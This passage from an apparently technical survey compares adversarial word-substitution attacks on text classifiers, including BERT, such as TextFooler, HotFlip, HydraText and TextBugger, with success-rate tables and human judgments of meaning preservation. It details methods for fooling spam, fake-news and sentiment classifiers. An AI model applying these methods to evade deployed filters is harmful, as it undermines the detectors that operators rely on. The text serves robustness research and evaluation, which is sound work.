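The problem becomes easy if the classifier's output is linear in the embeddings. The best gain from changing each word then doesn't depend on the other words, so the attacker can choose the *m* words with the largest gains. Lei and colleagues regard the method of Gong and colleagues as trying to solve this simplified problem. They object that a first-order estimate holds only very near the original embeddings, and the embeddings of even synonyms may be far apart.

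They propose a weaker assumption, that the gains are submodular, which means that they show diminishing returns. Let *f*(*S*) be the highest score for the target label that the attacker can reach by changing only the positions in the set *S*. The function is submodular if, whenever a set *X* is contained in a larger set *Y*, adding a position *x* to the smaller set helps at least as much:

*f*(*X* with *x*) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* with *x*) − *f*(*Y*)

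At each step, a greedy search adds the position that raises *f* most. Under diminishing returns, at least one of the *m* positions in the best solution closes at least 1/*m* of the remaining gap to the best score, so the greedy choice does too. After *m* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ of the original, which is less than 1/*e*. The greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the score.

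That does not mean it fools the classifier 63% as often. Suppose a text needs a rise of 3 to change its label and the best possible attack achieves 4. The greedy attack is guaranteed a rise of only about 2.5, so it may still fail.

Lei and colleagues prove diminishing returns for two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network with max pooling, and the conditions are strict:

- the groups of words that the filters read do not overlap;
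- the final layer has no negative weights;
- no replacement lowers any filter's response;
- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax layer, which converts scores to probabilities.

Max pooling makes returns diminish because it keeps only a filter's highest response. If one replacement raises that response to 5, another that produces a response of 4 adds nothing. But the proof shows this only for filters that read one word at a time, and it treats a wider group of words as a single unit. Replacing two words in the same group can have increasing returns. For example, if a filter responds only when its input exceeds 1.5 and each replacement adds 1, neither replacement has an effect alone, but the two together do.

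The second network is recurrent. Its running summary is a single number, its weights are positive, and its activation function is concave, meaning that the slope never increases. The guarantee covers neither network in the experiments, because the recurrent one had a summary of 512 numbers and the convolutional one used dropout. It helps explain why greedy attacks can work well, but it doesn't show how close these attacks came to the optimum.

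### A greedy attack with limits on distance

Lei and colleagues tested an attack that first paraphrases whole sentences and then replaces words. In the second step, it uses the gradient only to choose which words to try replacing. It picks the five with the longest gradients, in line with the norm argument, then runs the classifier on every combination of their permitted replacements and keeps the best one. If each of the five had 15 candidates, one round would require testing about a million texts, so the method is practical only if most words have far fewer.

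The attack considers at most 15 paraphrases for each word or sentence. Each paraphrase must have a similarity to the original of at least 0.75, based on word mover's distance (WMD), where 1 means identical. This rules out distant replacements before the search begins, whereas Gong and colleagues measured WMD after the attack. A second filter rejects changes that greatly alter the probability a language model assigns to the text. This filter is not applied to the emails because they contain too many garbled words.

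The attack could replace up to 20% of the words. It could also paraphrase up to 20% of the sentences in news articles and Yelp reviews and 60% of those in emails. Lei and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Dataset | Convolutional, before | Convolutional, under attack | Recurrent, before | Recurrent, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and fake news | 93.1% | 35.4% | 93.3% | 16.5% |
| Emails (spam or not) | 99.1% | 48.6% | 99.7% | 31.1% |
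| Yelp reviews | 93.6% | 23.1% | 96.4% | 30.0% |

They then switched off the sentence paraphrases and compared three ways of choosing word replacements. All three used the same candidates, the same convolutional classifiers and the same limits on changed words. The figures are attack success rates:

| Dataset | Limit on words | Gradient method, after Gong and colleagues | Greedy, one word at a time | Gradient-guided greedy |
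|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 9.9% | 26.2% | 39.7% |
| News | 20% | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 5% | 0.9% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| Emails | 20% | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 5% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 20.7% |
| Yelp | 20% | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The gradient method comes last in every row by a wide margin. This suggests that an attacker should check replacements on the classifier itself instead of trusting gradient estimates. It is weaker evidence that sparse replacement beats dense noise, because all three methods had the same limit on words. The gradient method, as Lei and colleagues describe it, also picks synonyms by their first-order estimates, which is not quite the same as adding noise and rounding.

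The gap between the two greedy methods probably has another cause. The classifiers used 5% dropout even while labelling the test texts, so their outputs varied at random. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from replacing one word can be too small to distinguish from this variation, whereas replacing five at once has a clearer effect. The gap might shrink against a classifier without dropout.

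In a small test, five readers saw 60 texts, half of them altered. They labelled altered emails and Yelp reviews as accurately as the originals, but their accuracy on news fell from 70% on the originals to 50% on the altered texts. They rated altered and original texts about equally likely to have been written by a human.

### When a few words are not enough

The norm argument is weak when the evidence for a label is spread evenly over many words. If all the gradients have the same length, *G* equals the average, and concentrating the change in a few words gains nothing per unit of distance. A sparse attack also needs many replacements in this case. If a text's score is 3 and no replacement lowers it by more than 0.25, the attack has to change at least 12 words to reach the boundary.

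Results from Lei and colleagues suggest that the benefit of replacing more words depends on the dataset. Raising the limit from 5% to 20% of words increased their method's success rate by only 6 percentage points on news but by 32 on emails. Differences in text length may explain part of this gap, since 5% of a long news article can already be dozens of words.

An important word may also have no acceptable replacement. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on whole words in short film reviews, with rules meant to preserve the meaning. Each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. The attack could not replace stop words or swap one form of a word for another. With one or two replacements, it found only 41 adversarial texts, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Without these rules it would have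 found more, but many of the extra texts would have had a different meaning.

The most serious difficulty for this argument is that the words that most affect the classifier are often the ones that matter most to the reader. A good sentiment classifier relies on the words that express the reviewer's opinion, so those words tend to have the largest gradients, and the direction that raises the loss tends to lead towards words of the opposite sentiment. Swapping "good" for "bad", an example Ebrahimi and colleagues also give, takes only one replacement but changes what the review means. A sparse attack is useful only if it finds words that matter much more to the classifier than to the reader.

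Sometimes changing many words works better. In one positive Yelp review from Lei and colleagues, the attack reworded one sentence about prices, turning "some of the big name conglomerates out there" into "some of the big names below". The classifier switched from 100% positive to 100% negative, although the sentence still praises the low prices. Across the Yelp reviews, replacing up to 10% of the words fooled the recurrent network on only about 5% of texts, but paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences before replacing words raised that to almost 60%.

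## Which attacks change least at equal strength?

Comparing how much two attacks change a text is fair only if they fool the classifier about equally often. Otherwise, averaging over successful attacks favors the weaker attack, because it succeeds mainly on texts that are easy to attack.

### One attack, two results

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2020) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with synonyms. It ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence falls when each is deleted, then works through them from the most important down. For each word, it tries up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech and rejects any that change the text's meaning too much according to a sentence-similarity score. If any of the remaining synonyms flip the label, the attack uses the one of these that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym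 that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Both Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler on the AG's News articles against recurrent classifiers with an accuracy of 91.3%:

| Experiment | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 68.1% | 12.2% |

Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. That rule makes TextFooler look both weaker and subtler, because it excludes the most heavily altered texts from the successes. The two teams trained their own classifiers and used different samples of articles, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. But whether TextFooler appears more or less visible than a rival that changes 15% of the words depends on which team's figures are used.

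The same bias can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm and their own attack, HydraText, on 786 short film reviews. The genetic algorithm fooled the classifier on about 488 reviews, changing an average of 11.16% of their words, while HydraText fooled it on about 684, changing an average of 11.31%. If the 196 reviews that HydraText altered most average more than 11.7% of words changed, then its other 488 average less than the genetic algorithm's. The 196 almost certainly do exceed 11.7%, because each extra replacement in a review of about 20 words adds 5 percentage points.

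Researchers still report single averages. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack that stops at its first success or after 20 generations of search. The paper reports the remaining accuracy and the mean share of words changed, which together give only one point on the trade-off curve.

### Six attacks at the same accuracy

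Xu and colleagues compared six attacks at three matched levels of accuracy. FGSM, FGVM and DeepFool were used with nearest-neighbour reconstruction, and HotFlip and TextFooler were the two sparse attacks. The sixth, TYC, is named after the initials of Tsai, Yang and Chen, who wrote *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification* (2019).

The targets were a convolutional network, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, and a version of the recurrent network with attention, which lets it give some words more weight than others. The three datasets were short restaurant reviews (yelp50), longer restaurant reviews (yelp200) and film reviews averaging 22 words (rt).

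Three automatic scores describe the altered texts. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many runs of one to four words in the altered text also occur in the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second score estimates similarity of meaning, and higher is better. The third estimates fluency. It is negative for most of these texts, and values nearer zero are better.

BLEU differs from the perturbation rate because it counts matching runs of up to four words, not just single words. In a 20-word text, replacing one word in the middle gives a BLEU of about 86. Replacing every fourth word leaves three-quarters of the words unchanged but gives a BLEU of 0, because no run of four stays intact.

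These are the results on yelp50 for the attention model, whose accuracy was 96.8% without an attack, at the strongest of the three levels:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Similarity of meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 | −34.5 |
| FGVM | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 | −12.6 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | −20.7 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 |
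| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 |

The small differences in accuracy can't explain this ranking. TextFooler lowered accuracy more than FGVM, TYC and HotFlip did and still has the best score in every column. FGSM and DeepFool lowered accuracy about one percentage point more than TextFooler, but their texts shared almost no runs of words with the originals. The order by BLEU was the same on the other two classifiers, with scores of at most 7.0 for the dense attacks, about 40 for TYC and about 80 for HotFlip.

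The dense attacks changed the text heavily even where they hardly weakened the classifier. At the mildest level, DeepFool took only 2.1 points off the attention model's accuracy, yet its texts had a BLEU of 20.1. HotFlip took off 4.3 points by replacing a single word, with a BLEU of 92.6.

Fluency sometimes improves as attacks get stronger. Between the mildest and the strongest level, FGVM's fluency score against the attention model improved from −17.7 to −9.3 while its BLEU fell from 29.1 to 4.6. Against the plain recurrent network, DeepFool's strongest setting had a fluency score of 0.5, the best in the comparison, and a BLEU of 2.9. A text can apparently score well on fluency and have almost nothing to do with the original, so the fluency score is only useful alongside a measure of similarity.

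### Where the sparse attacks differ

TextFooler is not the best attack in every case. On yelp50, Xu and colleagues could not get the convolutional network's accuracy below about 87% with TextFooler, whatever settings they tried. HotFlip lowered it to 70.8% with a BLEU of 84.7. TextFooler's strict synonym rules keep its changes mild but also limit how many predictions it can flip, so its trade-off curve levels off early on this classifier.

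On the longer restaurant reviews, HotFlip even had a higher BLEU than TextFooler at the strongest level (93.8 against 90.2), with accuracy at 77.0% and 75.7% respectively. But TextFooler kept far more of the meaning, scoring 88.2 against 62.9. Both results fit the attacks' designs. HotFlip needs few replacements but can make drastic ones, while TextFooler uses only synonyms, so it may need to replace an extra word or two.

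The datasets also differ in how much a single word can do:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost to one word, TextFooler | Accuracy lost to one word, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| rt (film reviews) | 29 points | 49 points |
| yelp50 | 10 points | 4 points |
| yelp200 | 4 points | 7 points |

Xu and colleagues suggest that film reviews are more descriptive and leave the verdict more ambiguous, whereas restaurant reviewers use blunt words such as "awesome" and "awful". That seems to me to explain the gap between films and restaurants, but not why HotFlip beats TextFooler on two datasets and loses on the third.

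### What changing one word at a time adds

Xu and colleagues concluded from the poor results of FGSM, FGVM and DeepFool that mapping perturbed embeddings directly back to words does not work for text. Their results for TYC suggest that at least part of the problem is that these dense attacks change many words at once. TYC also rounds to the nearest real word, but it replaces words one at a time. At the strongest level on yelp50, its BLEU was 41.2, while none of the dense attacks got above 4.6 against the same classifier.

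Much of the damage therefore seems to come from moving many words at once. Rounding probably does some damage too, since HotFlip, which scores real replacements instead of rounding, reached 80.0. This comparison is close to an ablation, an experiment that changes only one component, but the attacks also differ in how they pick words. TYC's advantage is also limited to similarity, since its fluency score of −20.7 was worse than those of FGVM and DeepFool.

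The search procedure also matters. Tsai and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier on IMDB with their "Global Search" and with "Greedy Search", a common white-box approach. Global Search produced stronger attacks with less distortion, which they measured by perplexity (how improbable a sentence is under a language model).

### What readers made of the same texts

Xu and colleagues then asked crowd workers about the three best attacks on yelp50, using the attention model and 50 altered reviews per attack at each of two levels. The workers had to pass a quiz first, and hidden control questions checked their attention. At the strongest level they answered as follows:

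| Texts | Bad paraphrase | Reads naturally | Same sentiment as original | Opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | not asked | 72% | 86% | 6% |
| TextFooler | 19% | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| HotFlip | 81% | 48% | 57% | 27% |
| TYC | 91% | 28% | 33% | 33% |

With 50 texts per attack, the gap between 74% and 72% is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between TextFooler and HotFlip on paraphrase is far too large to be chance. The second gap also shows a weakness in BLEU. HotFlip's texts kept most of the original wording, yet workers rejected four in five as paraphrases, presumably because the few changed words were important to the meaning. The similarity-of-meaning score, which put HotFlip far below TextFooler, matched the workers' judgments much better.

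Changing fewer words does not necessarily preserve a text's sentiment better. HotFlip preserved the sentiment 44% of the time at the mildest level and 57% at the strongest. Chance may account for some of that difference. HotFlip's limit of one replacement at the mildest level may also contribute, because the surest way to change the classification of a blunt restaurant review with one word is to replace the word that states the verdict.

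The workers judged that even TextFooler had switched the sentiment of 21% of its texts, so some of its apparent strength comes from changing what the reviews say. Xu and colleagues call this a way of cheating and found it in every attack they tested with readers.

### Strength against another classifier

An example that barely changes a text may fool only the classifier that the attacker used to build it. Xu and colleagues tested texts from TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler on a separate sentiment classifier based on BERT. TextFooler's texts, which ranked highest on quality, lowered the classifier's accuracy least, while TYC's, which ranked lowest, lowered it most.

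Xu and colleagues read TextFooler's examples and found that the attack had moved each text only just across the decision boundary, with nearly equal scores for the two labels. Another classifier's boundary is slightly different, so the same text may not cross it, and attacks that are equally strong against one classifier need not be equally strong against another. An attacker who has to practise on a substitute classifier would need to move texts further past its boundary and accept more visible changes.

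HydraText, which also looks for minimal changes, shows a similar loss. Its examples fooled BERT on 75% to 100% of texts, depending on the dataset, but lowered a recurrent classifier's accuracy by only 7 to 21 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call this good transferability, which overstates the result.

Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, compared their attack with DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors. On short film-review sentences, DeepWordBug changed almost six words per text and their attack changed about two. DeepWordBug's examples transferred better in 9 of 12 pairings of classifier and dataset, partly because it changed more words and partly because many classifiers turn a misspelt word into the same "unknown word" symbol, so the error does similar damage in each of them.

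### Row by row in TextBugger

*TextBugger* also compares FGSM and DeepFool, but without matching their strength. Each cell below shows the attack success rate, then the share of words changed. LR is logistic regression (a linear classifier), LSTM is a recurrent network, and MR is a set of short film reviews.

| Classifier and dataset | FGSM | DeepFool | *TextBugger* | Dominant dense attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
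| LR, MR | 32.4%, 4.3% | 35.2%, 4.9% | 92.7%, 6.1% | neither |
| LR, IMDB | 41.1%, 8.7% | 30.0%, 5.8% | 95.2%, 4.9% | neither |
| Convolutional, MR | 25.7%, 7.5% | 28.5%, 5.4% | 85.1%, 9.8% | DeepFool |
| Convolutional, IMDB | 36.2%, 10.6% | 23.9%, 2.7% | 90.5%, 4.2% | neither |
| LSTM, MR | 25.0%, 6.6% | 24.4%, 11.3% | 80.2%, 10.2% | FGSM |
| LSTM, IMDB | 31.5%, 9.0% | 26.3%, 3.6% | 86.7%, 6.9% | neither |

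On the long IMDB reviews, FGSM is consistently stronger, while DeepFool consistently changes fewer words. On the short reviews, each attack beats the other on both measures in one comparison. Where FGSM wins, its success rate is 0.6 percentage points higher, which is close to a tie, but it changed little more than half as many words as DeepFool.

DeepFool may change few words on IMDB partly because it succeeds only on easy texts. Suppose the averages cover only successful attacks, and FGSM could also have fooled the easiest 23.9% of reviews by changing 2.7% of their words. FGSM would then have had to change about 26% of the words in its other successes to average 10.6% overall. That is possible but seems high, so DeepFool probably did change fewer words on comparable reviews.

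Modifying 10% of the words at random fooled the classifiers on at most 2.7% of texts. The dense attacks succeeded far more often, so the gradient still provides useful information after rounding.

The *TextBugger* attack succeeded 54 to 58 percentage points more often than the better of the two dense attacks in every row. At least one dense attack changed fewer words in every row except logistic regression on IMDB. That comparison of words changed is weak evidence, because the dense attacks' averages may come from only the easiest quarter to two-fifths of the texts.

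A bigger problem is that attacks differ in what counts as a changed word. For each important word, the attack tries inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character, or replacing the whole word with a close neighbour. It keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most. Writing "fo0lish" for "foolish" hides the word from a classifier that has no entry for the misspelling, while a reader still understands it. FGSM and DeepFool cannot make such changes because they always round to a word in the vocabulary. But Meng and Wattenhofer point out that readers are likely to notice such misspellings and that a spelling checker can undo them.

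Mathai and colleagues ran their attack with and without typing errors, and adding them raised the success rate by 4 to 30 percentage points. If character edits have a similar effect in *TextBugger*, they explain only part of its lead. This is only a rough guide because the two attacks differ.

### Why the verdicts on DeepFool differ

Gong and colleagues argued that DeepFool produces high-quality texts. The IMDB results in *TextBugger*, where DeepFool changed 2.7% to 5.8% of the words, partly support this. Xu and colleagues, however, found that the texts barely resembled the originals.

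Selection accounts for some of this, since Gong and colleagues printed a few chosen examples and Xu and colleagues scored whole test sets. The type of classifier probably matters too. Gong and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, and at the mildest level on yelp50 the dense attacks were much less destructive against that kind of network:

| Attack | BLEU, convolutional | BLEU, recurrent | BLEU, recurrent with attention |
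|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.9 | 30.0 | 34.6 |
| FGVM | 89.0 | 19.6 | 29.1 |
| DeepFool | 68.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Max pooling would explain the difference, because it leaves many words with no gradient and therefore no noise, whereas almost every word in a recurrent network has some influence on the output. The attacks also reduced the convolutional network's accuracy slightly less, so the comparison favors them a little. At the next level of strength, most of the advantage disappeared, and BLEU against the convolutional network was between 16 and 21.

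Text length may contribute, since two changed words are easier to notice in a short restaurant review than in a 200-word film review. But longer texts did not help every dense attack. At the mildest level against the attention model, FGVM's BLEU rose from 29.1 on yelp50 to 55.4 on yelp200, while FGSM's fell from 34.6 to 13.8.

The evidence for Gong's ranking of the three dense attacks is also mixed. On yelp50, DeepFool preserved meaning better than FGSM and FGVM in six of the nine combinations of classifier and strength, but on the film reviews it was the worst of the three.

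*TextBugger* and Xu and colleagues report conflicting results on how much FGSM changes a text, and nothing above resolves the conflict. Both ran FGSM against recurrent networks on short film reviews, apparently from the same Rotten Tomatoes collection. In *TextBugger*, FGSM changed 6.6% of the words and had a success rate of 25.0%, which would lower accuracy from 80.1% to about 60%. Replacing two non-adjacent words in a 32-word review, which is about the same rate of change, would leave a BLEU of roughly 83. Xu and colleagues report a BLEU of 4.9, even though accuracy had fallen only to 66.3%.

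The two sets of figures cannot describe similar texts. The embeddings may have differed, and the distances between words determine how much noise survives rounding. The noise settings may also have differed, or one average may cover only successful attacks. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. The matched comparison deserves more weight on typical quality because it scored the texts on several measures at several strengths. However, it does not show that DeepFool necessarily ruins a long review when the target is a convolutional network.

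### Searching for the fewest changes

Most of these attacks try to flip the label, and they limit visible changes only through rules about which replacements are acceptable. HydraText instead optimizes for both fooling the classifier and changing few words. It keeps and improves a set of altered versions of the same text, in which any version that fools the classifier better than another also changes more words.

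In each round, the attack picks one version at random and makes three new ones from it: one with an extra word replaced, one with a replacement undone, and one with a replacement swapped for another. A new version joins the set unless an existing one dominates it, and when it joins, it replaces any existing version that it matches or beats on both goals.

Suppose the set for one review looks like this (the numbers are invented):

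| Words changed | Confidence in a wrong label | Label flipped? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | no |
| 1 | 30% | no |
| 2 | 45% | no |
| 4 | counts as 100% | yes |

If replacing one more word in the version with one change flips the label, the resulting version with two changes displaces both the failed version with two changes and the successful one with four. Failed versions are worth keeping because the attack can build on them to succeed with fewer changes.

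All successful texts get the same top score for fooling the classifier, so the one with the fewest changes dominates the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the set of undominated texts can therefore contain at most one successful text. HydraText uses multi-objective search but returns only that text, so the attacker can't choose among several successful ones.

These results are for a recurrent classifier on IMDB reviews of 10 to 100 words. PWWS is a greedy synonym attack, and particle swarm search moves a population of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far.

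| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 82.44% | 10.14% | 2,440 |
| PWWS | 70.54% | 6.54% | 121 |
| TextFooler | 99.66% | 5.60% | 214 |
| Particle swarm | 99.85% | 4.50% | 2,929 |
| HydraText | 99.90% | 3.66% | 1,175 |

The last three attacks are almost equally strong, so their shares of words changed can be compared directly. The cleanest comparison is between particle swarm search and HydraText, because both drew replacements from words that share the same basic units of meaning. HydraText changed 19% fewer words and used less than half as many queries. TextFooler needed far fewer queries than either.

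In nine of 15 pairings of classifier and dataset, HydraText dominated all four rivals on success and words changed. It changed the smallest share of words in every pairing except the one with the genetic algorithm described earlier. Five volunteers judged texts made to fool BERT on short film reviews. They gave the original label to 78% of HydraText's texts and 67% of those from particle swarm search, although the two attacks had similar success rates.

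A word count does not measure that difference in quality. In one review, both attacks changed one word of "a solid performance": HydraText changed it to "a dependable performance" and particle swarm search changed it to "a much performance".

The replacement words an attack may use can matter more than whether it has access to the classifier's scores. HydraText with access to scores succeeded on 70.1% of texts against the recurrent classifier on AG's News and changed 10.9% of the words. With access only to labels, it succeeded on 94.6% and changed 9.1%. The label-only version used synonyms instead of words with shared units of meaning, but it also made about 2.6 times as many queries.

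Mathai and colleagues come closer to producing a whole front, a set of solutions where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. Their attack evolves 64 candidate texts for up to 60 generations, scoring each on its effect on the classifier, word-by-word overlap with the original and similarity of meaning. It then picks one text from the final population using a formula that multiplies overlap by similarity and divides by a penalty for poor fluency.

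This attack was stronger than DeepWordBug and changed fewer words in all six pairings of classifier and dataset. Its average success rate was 65.7% on short film-review sentences and 36.5% on IMDB, compared with 43.9% and 18.1% for DeepWordBug. Liu and colleagues still judge it much weaker than attacks that pursue only one goal. The formula also sets the same balance between fluency and similarity for every text, so an attacker with different priorities would have to pick a different member of the final population.

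HydraText's output would be enough to draw a trade-off curve, because it gives the smallest number of changed words with which the attack found a success on each text. Drawing the curves for two attacks on the same texts would compare them at every level of visible change, without tuning either to a chosen accuracy.

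## Do few changed words and a small distance mean that readers notice nothing?

They do not, as two altered film reviews from *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* illustrate. In each review, the attack replaced a single word and the classifier changed its label:

| Change | Attack | *n*/*L* | WMD | Printed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cliché" to "TahitiNut" | DeepFool | 0.0050 | 0.0317 | 0 → 1 |
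| "4/10" to "7/10" | FGVM | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 1 → 0 |

Gong and colleagues do not explain which number stands for a positive review.

Both changes are tiny by either measure, and the second has the lowest WMD of the nine texts they printed. Any reader would stumble over "sooooooo TahitiNut", but that sentence is about a book, so the reviewer's opinion of the film is unchanged. "7/10" reads naturally, and nobody who sees only the altered review could tell that the original rating was lower. But the new rating changes the reviewer's verdict, so the classifier's new label may be correct.

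An attack can therefore fail with readers because the text looks wrong or because its message changes. The number of changed words and the distance don't distinguish these failures, since neither measure depends on whether the new word fits the sentence or how it affects the message.

Gong and colleagues concluded that WMD was a valid measure of quality but reported no ratings from readers. They also suggested building attacks that minimise WMD. Such attacks would make more swaps like the changed rating and fewer like "TahitiNut". The resulting texts would probably look more natural but could still reverse the writer's meaning.

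### Why opposites can be close neighbours

Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad", or "4/10" and "7/10", can be close together. Gong and colleagues defended nearest-neighbour replacement by pointing out that "clothing" lies near "shirt" and far from "dish". This shows only that neighbours tend to share a topic, as words with opposite meanings also do.

The problem also affects news reports. One report comes from a dataset in which grain is one of five topics. FGVM changed "GRAIN STOCKS" in the headline to "CARRYING STOCKS" and "grain stocks" in the text to "gas stocks". Only 1.5% of the words changed, but those words named the topic, so a person might well have relabelled the report too.

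### What counter-fitting repairs

One remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts trained embeddings to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings to choose replacement words.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined how well this works. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG's News articles and looked up synonyms for the sense in which each article used the word. They then tested whether cosine similarity could separate these synonyms from unsuitable words. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it is 1 when they point the same way.) On their scale, perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing 0.5:

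| Words to separate from the correct synonyms | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of a different sense of the word | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting almost solves the antonym problem, but it does little about words with several senses, because the embedding still gives each word a single point. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" could replace "recommend" but "urge" could not, although "urge" is a synonym in other sentences.

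The score for other forms of the same word is worse than guessing, because "recommends" is often closer to "recommend" than any synonym. A stricter similarity limit therefore favours changes of tense or number, which usually break the grammar.

Removing the antonyms also doesn't leave a list of synonyms. Among the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of a replaced word, Chiang and Lee found on average:

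- 0.22 synonyms in the right sense
- 1.01 synonyms in a wrong sense
- 1.55 other forms of the word
- no antonyms
- 27.22 words with none of these relations

They regard nearly all of the last group as unusable. That may be too harsh, since they relied on WordNet's synonym lists and didn't ask readers, who might accept some words that WordNet doesn't list.

PWWS takes replacements straight from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the text uses. Of 26,600 words that it replaced in news articles, about 20% received a synonym for the right sense and 75% a synonym for a wrong one.

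Counter-fitting would probably not have prevented the changed rating either, because it moves only pairs listed as synonyms or antonyms, and "4/10" and "7/10" are neither.

### Human ratings and stricter limits

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers each altered text next to its original and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree".

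The wording of the question can affect how people judge two texts. Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed.

In a second test, workers saw short film reviews one at a time and judged whether each was real or altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's texts as altered, but also 19% of the originals.

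Morris and colleagues then used ratings like these to tighten the attack's rules. They looked for the similarity at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was intact. Based on this, they raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum between the embeddings of the whole texts at 0.98. They also added an automatic grammar checker.

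The minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement also limits the distance between their embeddings. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity *s* are √(2 − 2*s*) apart, so raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the greatest allowed distance from 1 to about 0.45.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
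| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers now told real from altered short reviews with 58.8% accuracy, much closer to guessing.

Most of the fall in success came from the limit on how far a replacement could be from the original word. Without that limit, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Dropping the similar limit for whole texts raised it only to between 23% and 45%, and dropping the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. TextFooler's earlier success had depended mostly on replacements that were too far from the original words.

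Limiting the distance between each word and its replacement is stricter than requiring a low Word Mover's Distance (WMD). WMD averages over the whole document, so one terrible replacement in a 200-word review barely raises it. Under a per-word limit, "TahitiNut" would have to be close enough to the word it replaced, however little the rest of the review changed.

The grammar results look better than they are. Morris and colleagues report that no text from the stricter attack contained a new grammar error, but they used the same checker to reject errors during the attack and to count them. Chiang and Lee tested this checker on 1,039 grammatical news texts after changing an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. It detected an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Chiang and Lee also found that the stricter attack often relied on such changes of word form. The swap of "film" for "films"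 described earlier came from this attack, although that sentence stayed grammatical.

### How many replacements keep the meaning

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers judge individual word replacements instead of whole texts. The replacements came from four attacks on BERT models the researchers had trained to classify news and Yelp reviews. For each attack, workers saw 100 replacements, each inside a fragment of about 11 words. The workers rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, and an average above 5 ("somewhat agree") counted as acceptable.

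| Attack | Source of replacements | Mean rating | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted neighbours | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions | 1.85 | 3% |

The last two attacks use BERT to find words that fit a given position. Plenty of words fit "the service was ___", and many of them contradict the original review. PWWS did much better (3.83) when workers saw the two words without the fragment, as one would expect if its synonyms often have the wrong sense for the sentence.

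Hauser and colleagues counted a text as valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable. If each replacement is acceptable with probability *q*, independently of the others, a text with *i* replacements is valid with probability *q*ⁱ. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements were acceptable, so the probability is 24% for a text with one replacement, 6% with two and 1% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed gives an estimate of about 4% valid texts among TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% among BAE's.

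Each replacement may damage the meaning, which is a good reason to change few words. But changing only one word doesn't guarantee that the text will keep its meaning, since three in four of TextFooler's individual replacements did not preserve it.

The independence assumption is doubtful, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge. They think it leads the formula to overestimate how many attacked texts are valid, partly because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. The formula could also underestimate the number if acceptable replacements tend to occur in the same texts, perhaps because some texts contain many words with easy synonyms.

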